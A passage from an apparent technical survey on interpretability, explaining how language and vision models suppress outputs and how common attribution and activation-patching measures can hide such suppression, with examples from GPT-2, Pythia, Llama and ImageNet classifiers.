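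A made-up example shows why training might favour such a head. Suppose the model gives a copied word a probability of 90 percent and the head reduces this to 80 percent, doubling every other word's probability. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word, so the head increases the loss by 0.12 when the copied word is right and reduces it by 0.69 when the copied word is wrong. The head therefore lowers the average loss if copying is wrong more than about 15 percent of the time. The copied word remains the model's top choice in every case, because 80 percent is still the highest probability.

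McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 lowers GPT-2's average loss, although it makes predictions worse for almost as many words as it makes them better. Most of the heads in GPT-2's last few layers also hurt predictions for more than a quarter of words. A narrow task can therefore easily consist entirely of cases where a generally useful head is harmful.

On a different task, the same heads can appear to promote true answers. Given "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", GPT-2 usually repeats "Indonesian". Earlier research found that increasing the attention that L10H7 and L11H10 pay to the false answer makes the model give the true one more often. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment on 10,000 prompts. GPT-2 gave the true answer 412 times without intervention, 65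 times when they removed this attention and 5,274 times when they multiplied it by ten.

They then put the true answer in the first sentence. GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90 percent when they multiplied the heads' attention by five, and below 70 percent when they multiplied it by ten. Strengthening the heads should have done little harm if they picked out falsehoods, so the heads suppress copying whether the copied statement is true or false. At their usual strength, the heads also have little effect on this task, accounting for only about 350 extra correct answers in 10,000.

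We still don't know why training produces these heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may curb overconfidence or correct crude copying by earlier heads. L10H7 makes GPT-2's predictions less confident, while most heads make them more confident, but that could be a side effect. A third suggestion is that the heads offset a bias toward repeating the current word, which could arise because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them. This can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models that use separate matrices.

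*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model trained to sort lists, which is evidence that suppression does not always correct earlier copying. The model's suppressing head works in parallel with its copying head and receives none of that head's output, so it cannot be reacting to a mistake the copying head has just made. Suppression in this model seems to slightly adjust what the copying head does.

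### Copying develops before suppression

Researchers can also study why suppression appears by looking at when it emerges during training. Tigges and colleagues found that Name Movers and suppressing heads both emerge after about 2 to 8 billion of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens. *Copying Before Suppression* examines this period more closely and finds that copying emerges before suppression.

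Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer the wrong name. At its lowest point, after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in 31.7 percent of sentences, while guessing would give 50 percent. Its predictions of ordinary text kept improving during this period. Neither name was usually the model's top prediction at that stage, so the figure measures only which of the two it ranked higher.

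The researchers looked for attention heads that caused the wrong preference. They selected the heads on one set of sentences and tested them on another, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences in which no name was repeated. This shifted the preference towards the right name in every model they tested. To check that the heads were copying, they altered the heads' input at the first "John" to carry a different name. The heads then supported the new name.

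They also traced each model's main suppressing head, which lowers the repeated name's logit at the end of training, back through earlier training steps. At the low point, the head in the smallest model gave the second "John" less than 1 percent of its attention and had almost no effect on that name's logit. A thousand steps later, it gave the second "John" 85 percent of its attention and lowered the name's logit by 1.3. By the end of training, it lowered the logit by 6.2.

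To test whether this head could fix the early model, the researchers copied the head's final weights into the same head at the low point and changed nothing else. They also tested the fully trained models with the head's output replaced by an average.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| After adding the head's final weights | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
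| Share of the total later improvement | 35% | 68% | 41% |
| Accuracy after adding the weights | 69% | 89% | 81% |
| Final accuracy without the head's usual output | 78% | 90% | 99% |

The transplant raised accuracy from well below 50 percent to well above it, which shows that suppressing the rival can change which name ranks higher. The last row shows how much the final models depend on the head. Their accuracy is normally close to 100 percent, so losing the head reverses the ranking in about a fifth of sentences in the smallest model but hardly ever in the largest. Other parts of the 1-billion-parameter model almost always keep the right name ahead without it.

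This order of development fits the suggestion that suppression forms to correct crude copying, which McDougall and colleagues had proposed testing with training records. But the order alone doesn't prove it, and the researchers say they cannot explain why copying develops first. The low point also appeared in nine other training runs of the smallest model. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, the heads that later suppressed the repeated name also had almost no effect early in training.

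### Negation: building the right answer

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B use both suppression and construction to handle the word "not". To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model using suppression raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. A model using construction builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly raises the scores of words such as "mammal".

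In both models, attention in the early layers moves information about "not" to the phrase it applies to. Attention in the middle layers carries information about the combined phrase to the end of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues translated these middle layers' output into scores for words. When the prompt contained "not gas", the output raised the score for "solid", and when it contained "not in Asia", the output raised the score for "America". In more than 80 percent of the examples, at least one layer's ten most strongly raised tokens included a word related to the negated phrase. In more than 30 percent, the ten most strongly lowered tokens included a word related to the ruled-out concept, such as "Europeans" after "not in Europe".

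They conclude that construction plays the larger role. However, these percentages measure how often signs of each mechanism appear, not how much each contributes to the answer. Another language model judged which words were related, and one match in any layer counted as a sign. More words may also fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", which would make signs of construction easier to find. But other evidence supports the conclusion. Among features in later layers that favoured the right answer, the researchers found some that raised suitable words, such as "Windows" for operating systems that are "not open source", while the words these features lowered mostly made no sense.

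If models handle negation mainly by construction, a list of what supported a correct answer will include much of how the model handled "not". The list would be more misleading when the model gets the answer wrong, as when it completes "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Across six models, accuracy was between 45 and 58 percent on negated prompts, compared with more than 90 percent on the same prompts without negation. Yet in at least 95 percent of pairs, adding the negation shifted the logit difference towards the right answer.

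Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in later layers that promotes words commonly associated with the prompt, such as "bird" with "fly". To block this, from a certain layer onwards they let the final token attend only to itself and the first token. With the best choice of layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral. An explanation that listed only support for "bird" would reveal the shortcut but omit the weaker evidence for the right answer.

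### Lists and forbidden answers

In other tasks, a model has to avoid an answer that would otherwise be correct. For example, a model listing three Chinese cities should not name Beijing twice. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studied such lists in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which are similar in size to the models in the negation study.

Yan and Jia found that when a language model lists cities, it first raises the scores of all the candidate cities at each step, including "Beijing" after it has already written "Beijing". In later layers, attention heads attend to the previous answers and lower their scores, and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, lower them further. Lists of songs and films showed the same overall pattern.

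If someone asks why the model wrote "Shanghai" as its second city, a list of supporting evidence would include the fact that Shanghai is in China, but Beijing is too. The evidence against "Beijing" distinguishes the two, and it comes from the answer the model has just given.

Yan and Jia also tested whether the model uses its earlier answers by adding noise to its representation of them. Restoring the original activity in certain places then raised the probability of the next answer by as much as 55 percentage points. This confirms that the model uses its earlier answers but doesn't isolate suppression, because the earlier answers also help the model recall new ones. The study included only entirely correct lists, so it doesn't show whether failures of suppression cause repetition.

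Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested suppression more directly in *Forbidden Facts* by telling Llama-2 chat models to answer truthfully without using a certain word. For example, a model might be asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in but forbidden to say "California". Forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding an irrelevant word.

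The researchers divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components and found that 35 were enough to reproduce the full suppression. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, 36 and 34 components were enough. But the components worked in different ways. The most important head gave the forbidden word 57 percent of its attention, while another of the top twelve gave it almost none. The researchers couldn't fully explain why even one of the heads attended where it did.

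The researchers did find a way to trigger suppression by accident. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3 percent. When they changed the instructions to describe the model as an assistant "from California", that probability fell to 17.7 percent and "San Francisco" became the top answer. They then replaced the output of just the strongest suppressing head with its output on the original prompt, and "California" returned to first place at 37.3 percent. So that one head had determined which answer ranked first. An explanation of "San Francisco" that included only what supported it would leave out the cause of the error.

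Competition between answers may also change as models grow. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) tracks how models' preferences change from layer to layer on questions with a tempting wrong answer. GPT-2 favoured the wrong answer throughout. OLMo-2 13B favoured it in the middle layers and then switched to the right one, while Llama-3.1 405B consistently favoured the right answer. These measurements show which answer was ahead in each layer, but not whether a switch came from suppressing the wrong answer or from adding support for the right one.

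### Less confidence, same answer

Suppression often changes a model's confidence without changing its answer. In the Mary and John sentence, the Negative Name Movers make "Mary" less likely, but McDougall and colleagues note that this isn't enough to change GPT-2's top prediction. An explanation that leaves out these heads could still show why "Mary" ranked above "John", but not the size of its lead.

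*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes "entropy neurons", which affect almost only the model's confidence and appear in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and several other models. These neurons lengthen the model's final vector by writing to parts of it that have almost no effect on any logit. The model then rescales the vector to a standard length, which shrinks the parts that determine the logits.

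All the logits therefore move closer together while staying in nearly the same order. If we halve the three logits in the husky example, the probability of "husky" falls from 73.0 to 60.8 percent, but "husky" still ranks first. When GPT-2 is continuing a repeated passage, entropy neurons lower its confidence in the next word. These neurons help explain the word's probability but hardly affect its ranking.

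Other neurons are more selective. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes "suppression neurons" that each lower the scores of a group of related tokens, such as those containing an opening bracket. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) examines such neurons in the last layers of OLMo-7B. Many neurons that respond to a particular token also lower that token's score, including more than 80 percent of those in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023).

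Neurons that suppress tokens are common enough that leaving them out of an explanation is risky, but their number doesn't show how often they determine an output. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that, in the final few layers, they outnumber the neurons that raise groups of tokens. It suggests that they may either suppress unlikely tokens, making the model more certain, or suppress the leading token, making it less certain. Only intervening on a particular decision can show whether the ranking would have been different without them.

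The most detailed accounts of suppression come from models with at most a few billion parameters and from tasks with one-word answers. Even in these tasks, an attention head's effect can depend on the type of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that favoured the false answer copied from the prompt when the answer was a place, but the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect across all the prompts was close to zero.

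## How the choice of measurement hides suppression

Researchers can intervene directly on a suppressing head and still miss the suppression, because the result depends on which score they record and how the rest of the network responds.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching is the standard way to find the parts of a language model that matter for an answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

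1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal activity.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the altered prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one part with its saved output from the clean run.

If "Paris" is more likely in the patched run than in the corrupted run, the patched part helps produce "Paris". Restoring a part that suppresses "Paris" makes it less likely.

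The researcher also has to choose a measure of the change. One option is the probability of the original answer. Another is the logit difference (LD) between the original answer and the answer to the altered prompt, usually scaled so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

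A third option, the KL divergence, measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens are from those in the clean run.

### A probability near zero can hardly fall

Zhang and Nanda compared these measures in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They corrupted each sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one attention head at a time and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

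Measuring the logit difference revealed both Negative Name Movers, the heads that lower the right answer's score. Measuring the probability of "Mary" revealed L10H7 but missed L11H10. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, nearly three quarters of the total, but a head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as found.

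L11H10's effect was small only when measured as a change in probability. On a single prompt, a fall in the probability of "Mary" from 0.03 to 0.008 would mean that its logit had dropped by about 1.35 relative to the other tokens. The same drop would lower a probability of 0.5 to about 0.21.

When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was 0.0005. Both suppressing heads still stood out when measured by logit difference, but neither did when measured by probability.

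A suppressing head's effect on probability is easier to detect when the corruption leaves the answer more likely. Adding random noise to the second "John" left "Mary" with a probability of 0.13, and both heads were then detectable by measuring probability. But a Duplicate Token head, which normally helps, also appeared harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and they recommend swapping names instead.

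Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, where the right answer starts out likely. Probability can hide suppression there too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a probability close to 1 barely rises however much the logit increases, so disabling a suppressing head may seem to do almost nothing.

With the name swap, the KL divergence also detected both suppressing heads, although it compares the probabilities of all the tokens without using a foil. Detecting suppression on this task therefore did not require a contrast between two chosen outputs.

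### What a logit difference leaves out

Zhang and Nanda's main argument for the logit difference is that it excludes effects common to both answers. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names equally. This increases the logit and probability of "Mary" but leaves the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. They think such a head shouldn't count as part of the circuit that chooses between the two names.

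Heimersheim and Nanda add that logits suit transformers because each part of the model adds its output to a running total. A part that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other parts have added. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), it is standard practice to measure how much of the logit difference a patch recovers.

The same property makes the logit difference unsuitable for other questions. If someone asks why GPT-2 continued with a name instead of "the", the head that raises all names may be the most important part of the answer, but a contrast between "Mary" and "John" hides it.

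A logit difference can also give false positives. Suppose "John" has a logit of 5 and "Mary" a logit of 1 in the corrupted run, a difference of −4, and the difference in the clean run is +4. A patch that damages the model by halving every logit changes the difference to −2. On the usual scale this is an effect of 0.25, as if the patched part had restored a quarter of the model's preference for "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' scores separately.

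### Scoring a circuit that leaves out its opponents

Suppressing parts also make it hard to judge whether researchers have found a complete circuit. Suppose the supporting parts of a model add 8 to the logit difference and the suppressing parts subtract 4, leaving 4. A circuit with half the support and no suppression also gives 4, so it seems to reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly even though it is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

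*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, uses two scores to try to address this problem. The first rewards methods for finding parts that help the model perform a task. The second measures how closely circuits of various sizes match the full model's preference for the right answer, and is meant to cover suppressing parts too. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the second may be more useful for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour.

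But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out a flaw in the second score. The benchmark builds these circuits by adding the parts with the largest effects first, regardless of sign. If a method correctly identifies a strong suppressing head, the benchmark adds that head early, which can pull a small circuit's performance far below the full model's and worsen the method's score.

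### Fast searches miss indirect suppression

Patching every connection in a model one at a time is slow, so researchers often use edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested this method on the Mary and John task in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. When they kept only about 6 percent of GPT-2 small's connections, the method failed to recover all four S-Inhibition heads, which keep the model from answering "John".

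Gu, Nair and colleagues explain that the S-Inhibition heads have low individual scores because they work by influencing other heads. The sign of the effect wasn't the problem, because the method ranks connections by absolute size and these heads help the right answer anyway.

Estimating effects with gradients may hide suppression further. Suppose a Name Mover gives "John" 1 percent of its attention because the S-Inhibition heads steer it away. If removing their signal raises the attention score for "John" by 4, its share of the attention rises to about 36 percent. The gradient predicts a rise to just 5 percent, because it measures only the effect of a tiny change from the starting point. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives the general rule that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$.

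Gu, Nair and colleagues kept all four heads by using the fast method only to discard the least promising connections, then searching the rest with a slower method. The combined search took 1,579 seconds, compared with 4 for the fast method alone and 2,921 for the slower method alone. They tested only this task and model.

### When suppression has a positive score

Even an attribution of a logit difference can give a misleading impression of suppression. *Every Component Is a Lookup* introduces UNPACK, a method that traces a logit difference back through the network and divides it among the words of the prompt. In the Mary and John sentence, the second "John" triggers the suppression of "John". But its score for "John" over "Mary" was positive, averaging 7.3 percent of the total positive credit over 100 prompts. GPT-2 also tends to copy names it has read, so the second "John" both supports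 "John" as an answer and counts against it.

To separate the two effects, the paper used similar sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Here "Anna" received 23.9 percent of the credit for the output "Anna" and 8.7 percent of the credit for one of the other names. The second figure is an estimate of the credit a name gets just for being in that position. The repeated "John" received slightly less than 8.7 percent, so suppression had cancelled all the extra credit we would expect from copying.

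Two of the three other methods in the test also gave the repeated name much less credit than the unrepeated one, though the amounts differed. The third method gives no negative scores, and its scores do not depend on which output is being explained. It gave "Anna" 7.2 percent whether the output was "Anna" or another name, so it could not detect copying.

The suppression became visible only when the researchers compared sentences as well as outputs. The paper also warns that a high score doesn't prove that a part was necessary. Parts in GPT-2's first layer received high scores whether or not a name was repeated, much as a constant would.

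### Self-repair

Removing a part can also mislead because the rest of the network may partly compensate. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the copying head also stops the suppression, so the logit falls by only 2. A researcher who recorded only that fall would underestimate the copying head's effect and overlook the suppressing head.

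This compensation is known as self-repair. McDougall and colleagues measured it by removing GPT-2 small's three Name Movers and calculating how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two Negative Name Movers accounted for 39 percent of the repair, almost entirely because they now subtracted less. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which normally contribute little but start copying "Mary" when the Name Movers are removed. The final score alone doesn't show how much each kind of repair contributed.

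Backup heads are also easy to miss because removing one from an intact model changes little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds them by removing the main heads first and then measuring how much more each remaining head matters than it did before.

We might think of self-repair as a reaction to damage, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposition is there all along. Instead of deleting a signal, they turned it down in steps, from its normal strength ($\lambda=1$) through neutral (0) to its opposite (−1). A part that switched on in response to damage would do nothing at first and then change abruptly. A part that always opposed the signal would change steadily, and they found that its contribution $E$ to the answer roughly followed a straight line:

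$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part's contribution when the signal is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the part responds to the signal. If $\gamma$ is negative, the part counteracts the signal, and does so less as the signal weakens.

Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true. Of 81 small parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably, and 52 of those worked against it. The researchers had chosen parts linked to words about truth and falsity, so these numbers don't measure how common opposition is in the whole network. In GPT-2 small's Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal.

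This evidence supports including such parts in an explanation of the undamaged model, since they were already affecting its scores. But the amount of suppression may depend on model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured it on the same task in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to directly take away 0.5 of the logit difference.

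| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression before any damage | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Share of the loss offset by weaker suppression | about 73% | just over 10% |
| Final change in the logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |

In the smallest model, the network more than made up for the loss. In the largest, most of the loss remained, partly because there was little suppression to release. But Gupta and colleagues counted only two heads in each model as suppressors. If the largest model spreads suppression over many heads, these figures would leave some of it out.

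### Writers and cancellers

Removing supporting and suppressing parts together can hide both when their effects are equally strong. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found such a case in Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four examples. In the prompt "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", the label is A if the two numbers add up to more than 7, so the model should continue with "A". In a second version of the task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by a certain number.

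Wang looked for attention heads that were sensitive to the examples and sorted them into "writers", which support the right label, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Wang then removed each group on 500 new prompts and measured the change in the logit difference between the right and wrong labels.

| Rule and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy without cancellers |
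|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Threshold, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Threshold, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Divisibility, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Divisibility, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In the first row, removing the groups of heads separately shows two substantial effects that cancel. Removing all 14 heads together would barely change the average logit difference, so anyone who ran only that test might conclude that the heads didn't matter.

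Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But guessing would give about 50 percent, so these models could barely do the task. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zero, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. The logit difference still moved in the same direction in all six settings, so the evidence that these heads suppress the right label is stronger than the evidence that the models would do better without them.

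An average logit difference can also hide changes in individual decisions. For the 410-million-parameter model on the divisibility rule, removing both groups lowered the average by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. This can happen if the difference falls from 3 to 2 on one prompt, where the answer stays right, and rises from −0.1 to 0.1 on another, where the answer changes from wrong to right.

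Ranking heads by effect size also produced an unbalanced selection. On the threshold rule, the 20 highest-ranked heads in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rule, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

The same heads can also help on one task and hurt on another. Wang removed the cancellers that the smallest model used for the threshold rule while the model was producing antonyms. The logit of the right antonym fell by 1.56, so the group appeared to support the right answer. On questions about capital cities, removing the group raised the right answer's logit, as it had on the original task. However, these tests measured only the right answer's logit. Some of the change could have been common to many words, which would have reduced its effect on the model's choice.

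### Different analysts, different circuits

Even if everyone used the logit difference, they might find different circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same description of a model. The study analysed GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task with 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the search method, the kind of ablation and the measure of success. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

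Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, which made up 41.1 percent of the results, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5 percent, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. The measure of success mattered more than any other single setting, but analyses that used the same measure still disagreed 59.4 percent of the time.

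Much of the disagreement was about how many connections to keep. Among circuits of the same size, the statements conflicted on the main layers 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits. The searches found real information about the model, but not enough for analysts to agree reliably on where the behaviour takes place.

More than half of the analyses, and 68 percent of those that used the logit difference, produced no circuit that met the study's criteria. The study covered only one model and one task, and it relied on fast gradient-based searches. Its results are therefore a reason to distrust a circuit from a single automated search, but they are weaker evidence about the Name Movers and the heads that oppose them, which several teams have tested with direct interventions.

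## Decisions that depend on what is absent

The suppressing heads in GPT-2 respond to something in the prompt, such as a repeated name. A model's choice can also depend on the absence of something that would have lowered the chosen output's score or raised a competing output's. Explanations that list only what supports the chosen output tend to miss this, and contrastive explanations can miss it too.

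Suppose the husky, wolf and flute classifier labels a picture with pointed ears and snow but no blue eyes "wolf", by 5.0 to 4.0 over "husky". The ears add the same amount to both scores and the snow adds 1.0 more to "wolf", so an attribution of the difference gives the snow as the only reason. But if the picture had also shown blue eyes, "husky" would have won by 5.5 to 4.5. The attribution omits the absence of blue eyes because a feature with the value 0 contributes 0 to every score.

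We could instead measure each feature against its average. If half of all pictures showed blue eyes, their absence would count 1.0 toward "wolf" over "husky". This works for tabular data with a column for blue eyes. A heatmap, however, has to assign the credit to some part of the picture, and if the animal's eyes are shut, no part is an obvious choice.

### Neurons that respond to absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this kind of dependence an encoded absence. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation:

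$$f_j([x,\,C=1])<f_j([x,\,C=0])$$

Here $f_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and $x$ is the rest of the input, which stays the same.

A neuron that fires when a concept is absent needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept, and some source of positive input. Suppose a neuron receives +2 when the network detects a red coat and −2 when it detects a spaniel's snout. Its activation is 2 for a red-coated dog without that snout and 0 for one with it. The positive input could also be the same for every picture.

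Fruit flies have neurons that rightward motion activates and leftward motion inhibits. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so these neurons help the fly tell it apart from an object moving only to the right.

The definition is broad because any suppressive evidence counts as an encoded absence for the inputs that lack it. For example, blue eyes lower the wolf score in our classifier by 0.5, so the wolf output encodes their absence.

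For output scores, the definition also depends on arbitrary shifts that add the same amount to every logit and so cancel in the softmax. If we add 0.5 to every logit whenever blue eyes are present, the wolf output no longer encodes their absence, but the picture above still gets the label "wolf" only because it lacks blue eyes.

### The green pixel

Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. Each image had 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or a mix of the two, and half the images also had one green pixel. The network had one output for "green" and one for "no green". Its weights show that the other colours raise the "no green" score and that a green pixel lowers it.

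The researchers then used integrated gradients to explain the "no green" score for an image without a green pixel. The map highlighted only the red and blue pixels. These pixels raise the score, but they are just as common in images with a green pixel, so they are not evidence for either answer.

Comparing the two outputs on this image would not help. The red and blue pixels also lower the "green" score, so subtracting one map from the other would mark the same pixels even more strongly. The resulting map would correctly divide the difference between the scores but still show nothing about green.

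### Two ways to reveal an absence

One remedy is to explain a class's score on images of other classes, which Hesse and colleagues call non-target attribution. When they mapped the "no green" score for an image that contained a green pixel, that pixel had a negative value. Non-target attribution requires a method that keeps negative values, which standard Grad-CAM does not.

The other remedy is to look for inputs that minimise a neuron's activation. Researchers often try to understand a neuron by finding the images that activate it most, but the spaniel snouts that inhibit our red-coat neuron would appear in the images that activate it least. The search has to use the neuron's value before the network sets negative values to zero, because afterwards an inhibited neuron looks the same as an idle one.

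Neither calculation is new, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, but researchers had not used them to look for absences. Both remedies examine other inputs rather than a rival output for the same input, so neither requires a foil.

Mapping negative attributions for each class's score on images of every other class takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes, and a negative value may be noise. To reduce the computation, Hesse and colleagues first found the image patches that activated each neuron least, then mapped only the images containing those patches. The total negative attribution averaged 178 for these images and 112 for random ones, so the method finds more inhibition than random selection would, but random images also show a lot of it.

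### How common encoded absences are

Hesse and colleagues next tested three ImageNet classifiers. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classification head, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch came from the image regions that activated the channel least, from those that activated it most, or from a random place. The table gives the average activation.

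| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches lowered the average by about two thirds, although each patch covers less than 5 percent of a picture at the usual input size. The random patches lowered it by only a tenth, so covering part of the picture cannot explain most of the fall. The effect was smaller in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, whose figures aren't comparable with the others because the researchers measured only the lowest activation among its image patches.

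Compared with random patches, the least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Inhibition is therefore widespread, but these counts don't establish that it often decides the label, since almost any neuron with negative connections will have some input that lowers its activation.

The researchers also measured the effect on labels. For each picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the picture's border. This changed the label in 84 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But a patch that shows another animal's face can support a rival label as well as suppress the original one. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activations, the label changed in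 8.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for random patches.

Most of the first effect therefore depended on activations that the patches raised. Hesse and colleagues consider the 8.2 percent figure conservative because they chose patches for only one channel. Even so, it is a better indication of how often suppression alone can change a label than the 84 percent figure.

They also looked at what the channels respond to. One channel that supports "Border collie" was least active for patches showing features of the Leonberger, another dog breed. They repeatedly saw channels that supported one class while encoding the absence of features from similar classes. If this pattern is general, the evidence supporting the winning class already includes evidence about its close rivals. However, they show only three examples and chose the displayed patches by hand.

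### A shortcut that survived its first correction

Absent features matter in practice when someone tries to remove a bias. In a public collection of skin photographs, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to rely on them. Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

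A common correction penalises the network during training whenever the attribution for the correct label falls on the patch. This discourages the network from using the patch as support for "benign". But the network can still use the patch to lower the "malignant" score, which makes the absence of a patch a reason to predict cancer. Hesse and colleagues therefore also penalised the patch's effect on the "malignant" score. The table shows accuracy on new images.

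| Training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on the "benign" score | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on both scores | 89% | 81% | 59% |

On images without patches, the network with both penalties matched the 81 percent accuracy of one trained on unbiased images. But it was still biased, recognising 88 percent of malignant lesions without a patch and only 43 percent of those with one. In a vision transformer, adding the second penalty made less difference, raising accuracy with reversed patches from 56 to 60 percent.

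This experiment supports comparing outputs. For a benign image with a patch, an attribution of the "benign" score minus the "malignant" score would include both uses of the patch, while the usual attribution includes only one. But if a malignant image has no patch, neither attribution could highlight one, even though the missing patch may be why the network predicted cancer.

### What a counterfactual leaves open

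Counterfactual explanations can fail to show whether a model relies on something being absent, even though they change the input. Hesse and colleagues tested one such method on the green-pixel network. The method takes two images from different classes and finds the region of one that changes the label when replaced with a region of the other. It correctly picked out the green pixel, but this didn't show whether the network relied on the presence of green to answer "green", on its absence to answer "no green", or on both.

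The ambiguity arises because a swap removes one thing and adds another. Suppose replacing a dog's blue eyes with brown ones changes the label from "husky" to "wolf". Recording both logits before and after the swap would show which score changed, but not whether removing blue or adding brown changed it. Separating the two effects would require an image with neither eye color, which is as hard to define for a photograph as a pertinent negative is.

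The distinction matters to someone repairing the network, because a correction aimed at one use of the patch can leave the other in place, as it did in the skin classifier. Someone who only wants to know which change would alter the label doesn't need the distinction.

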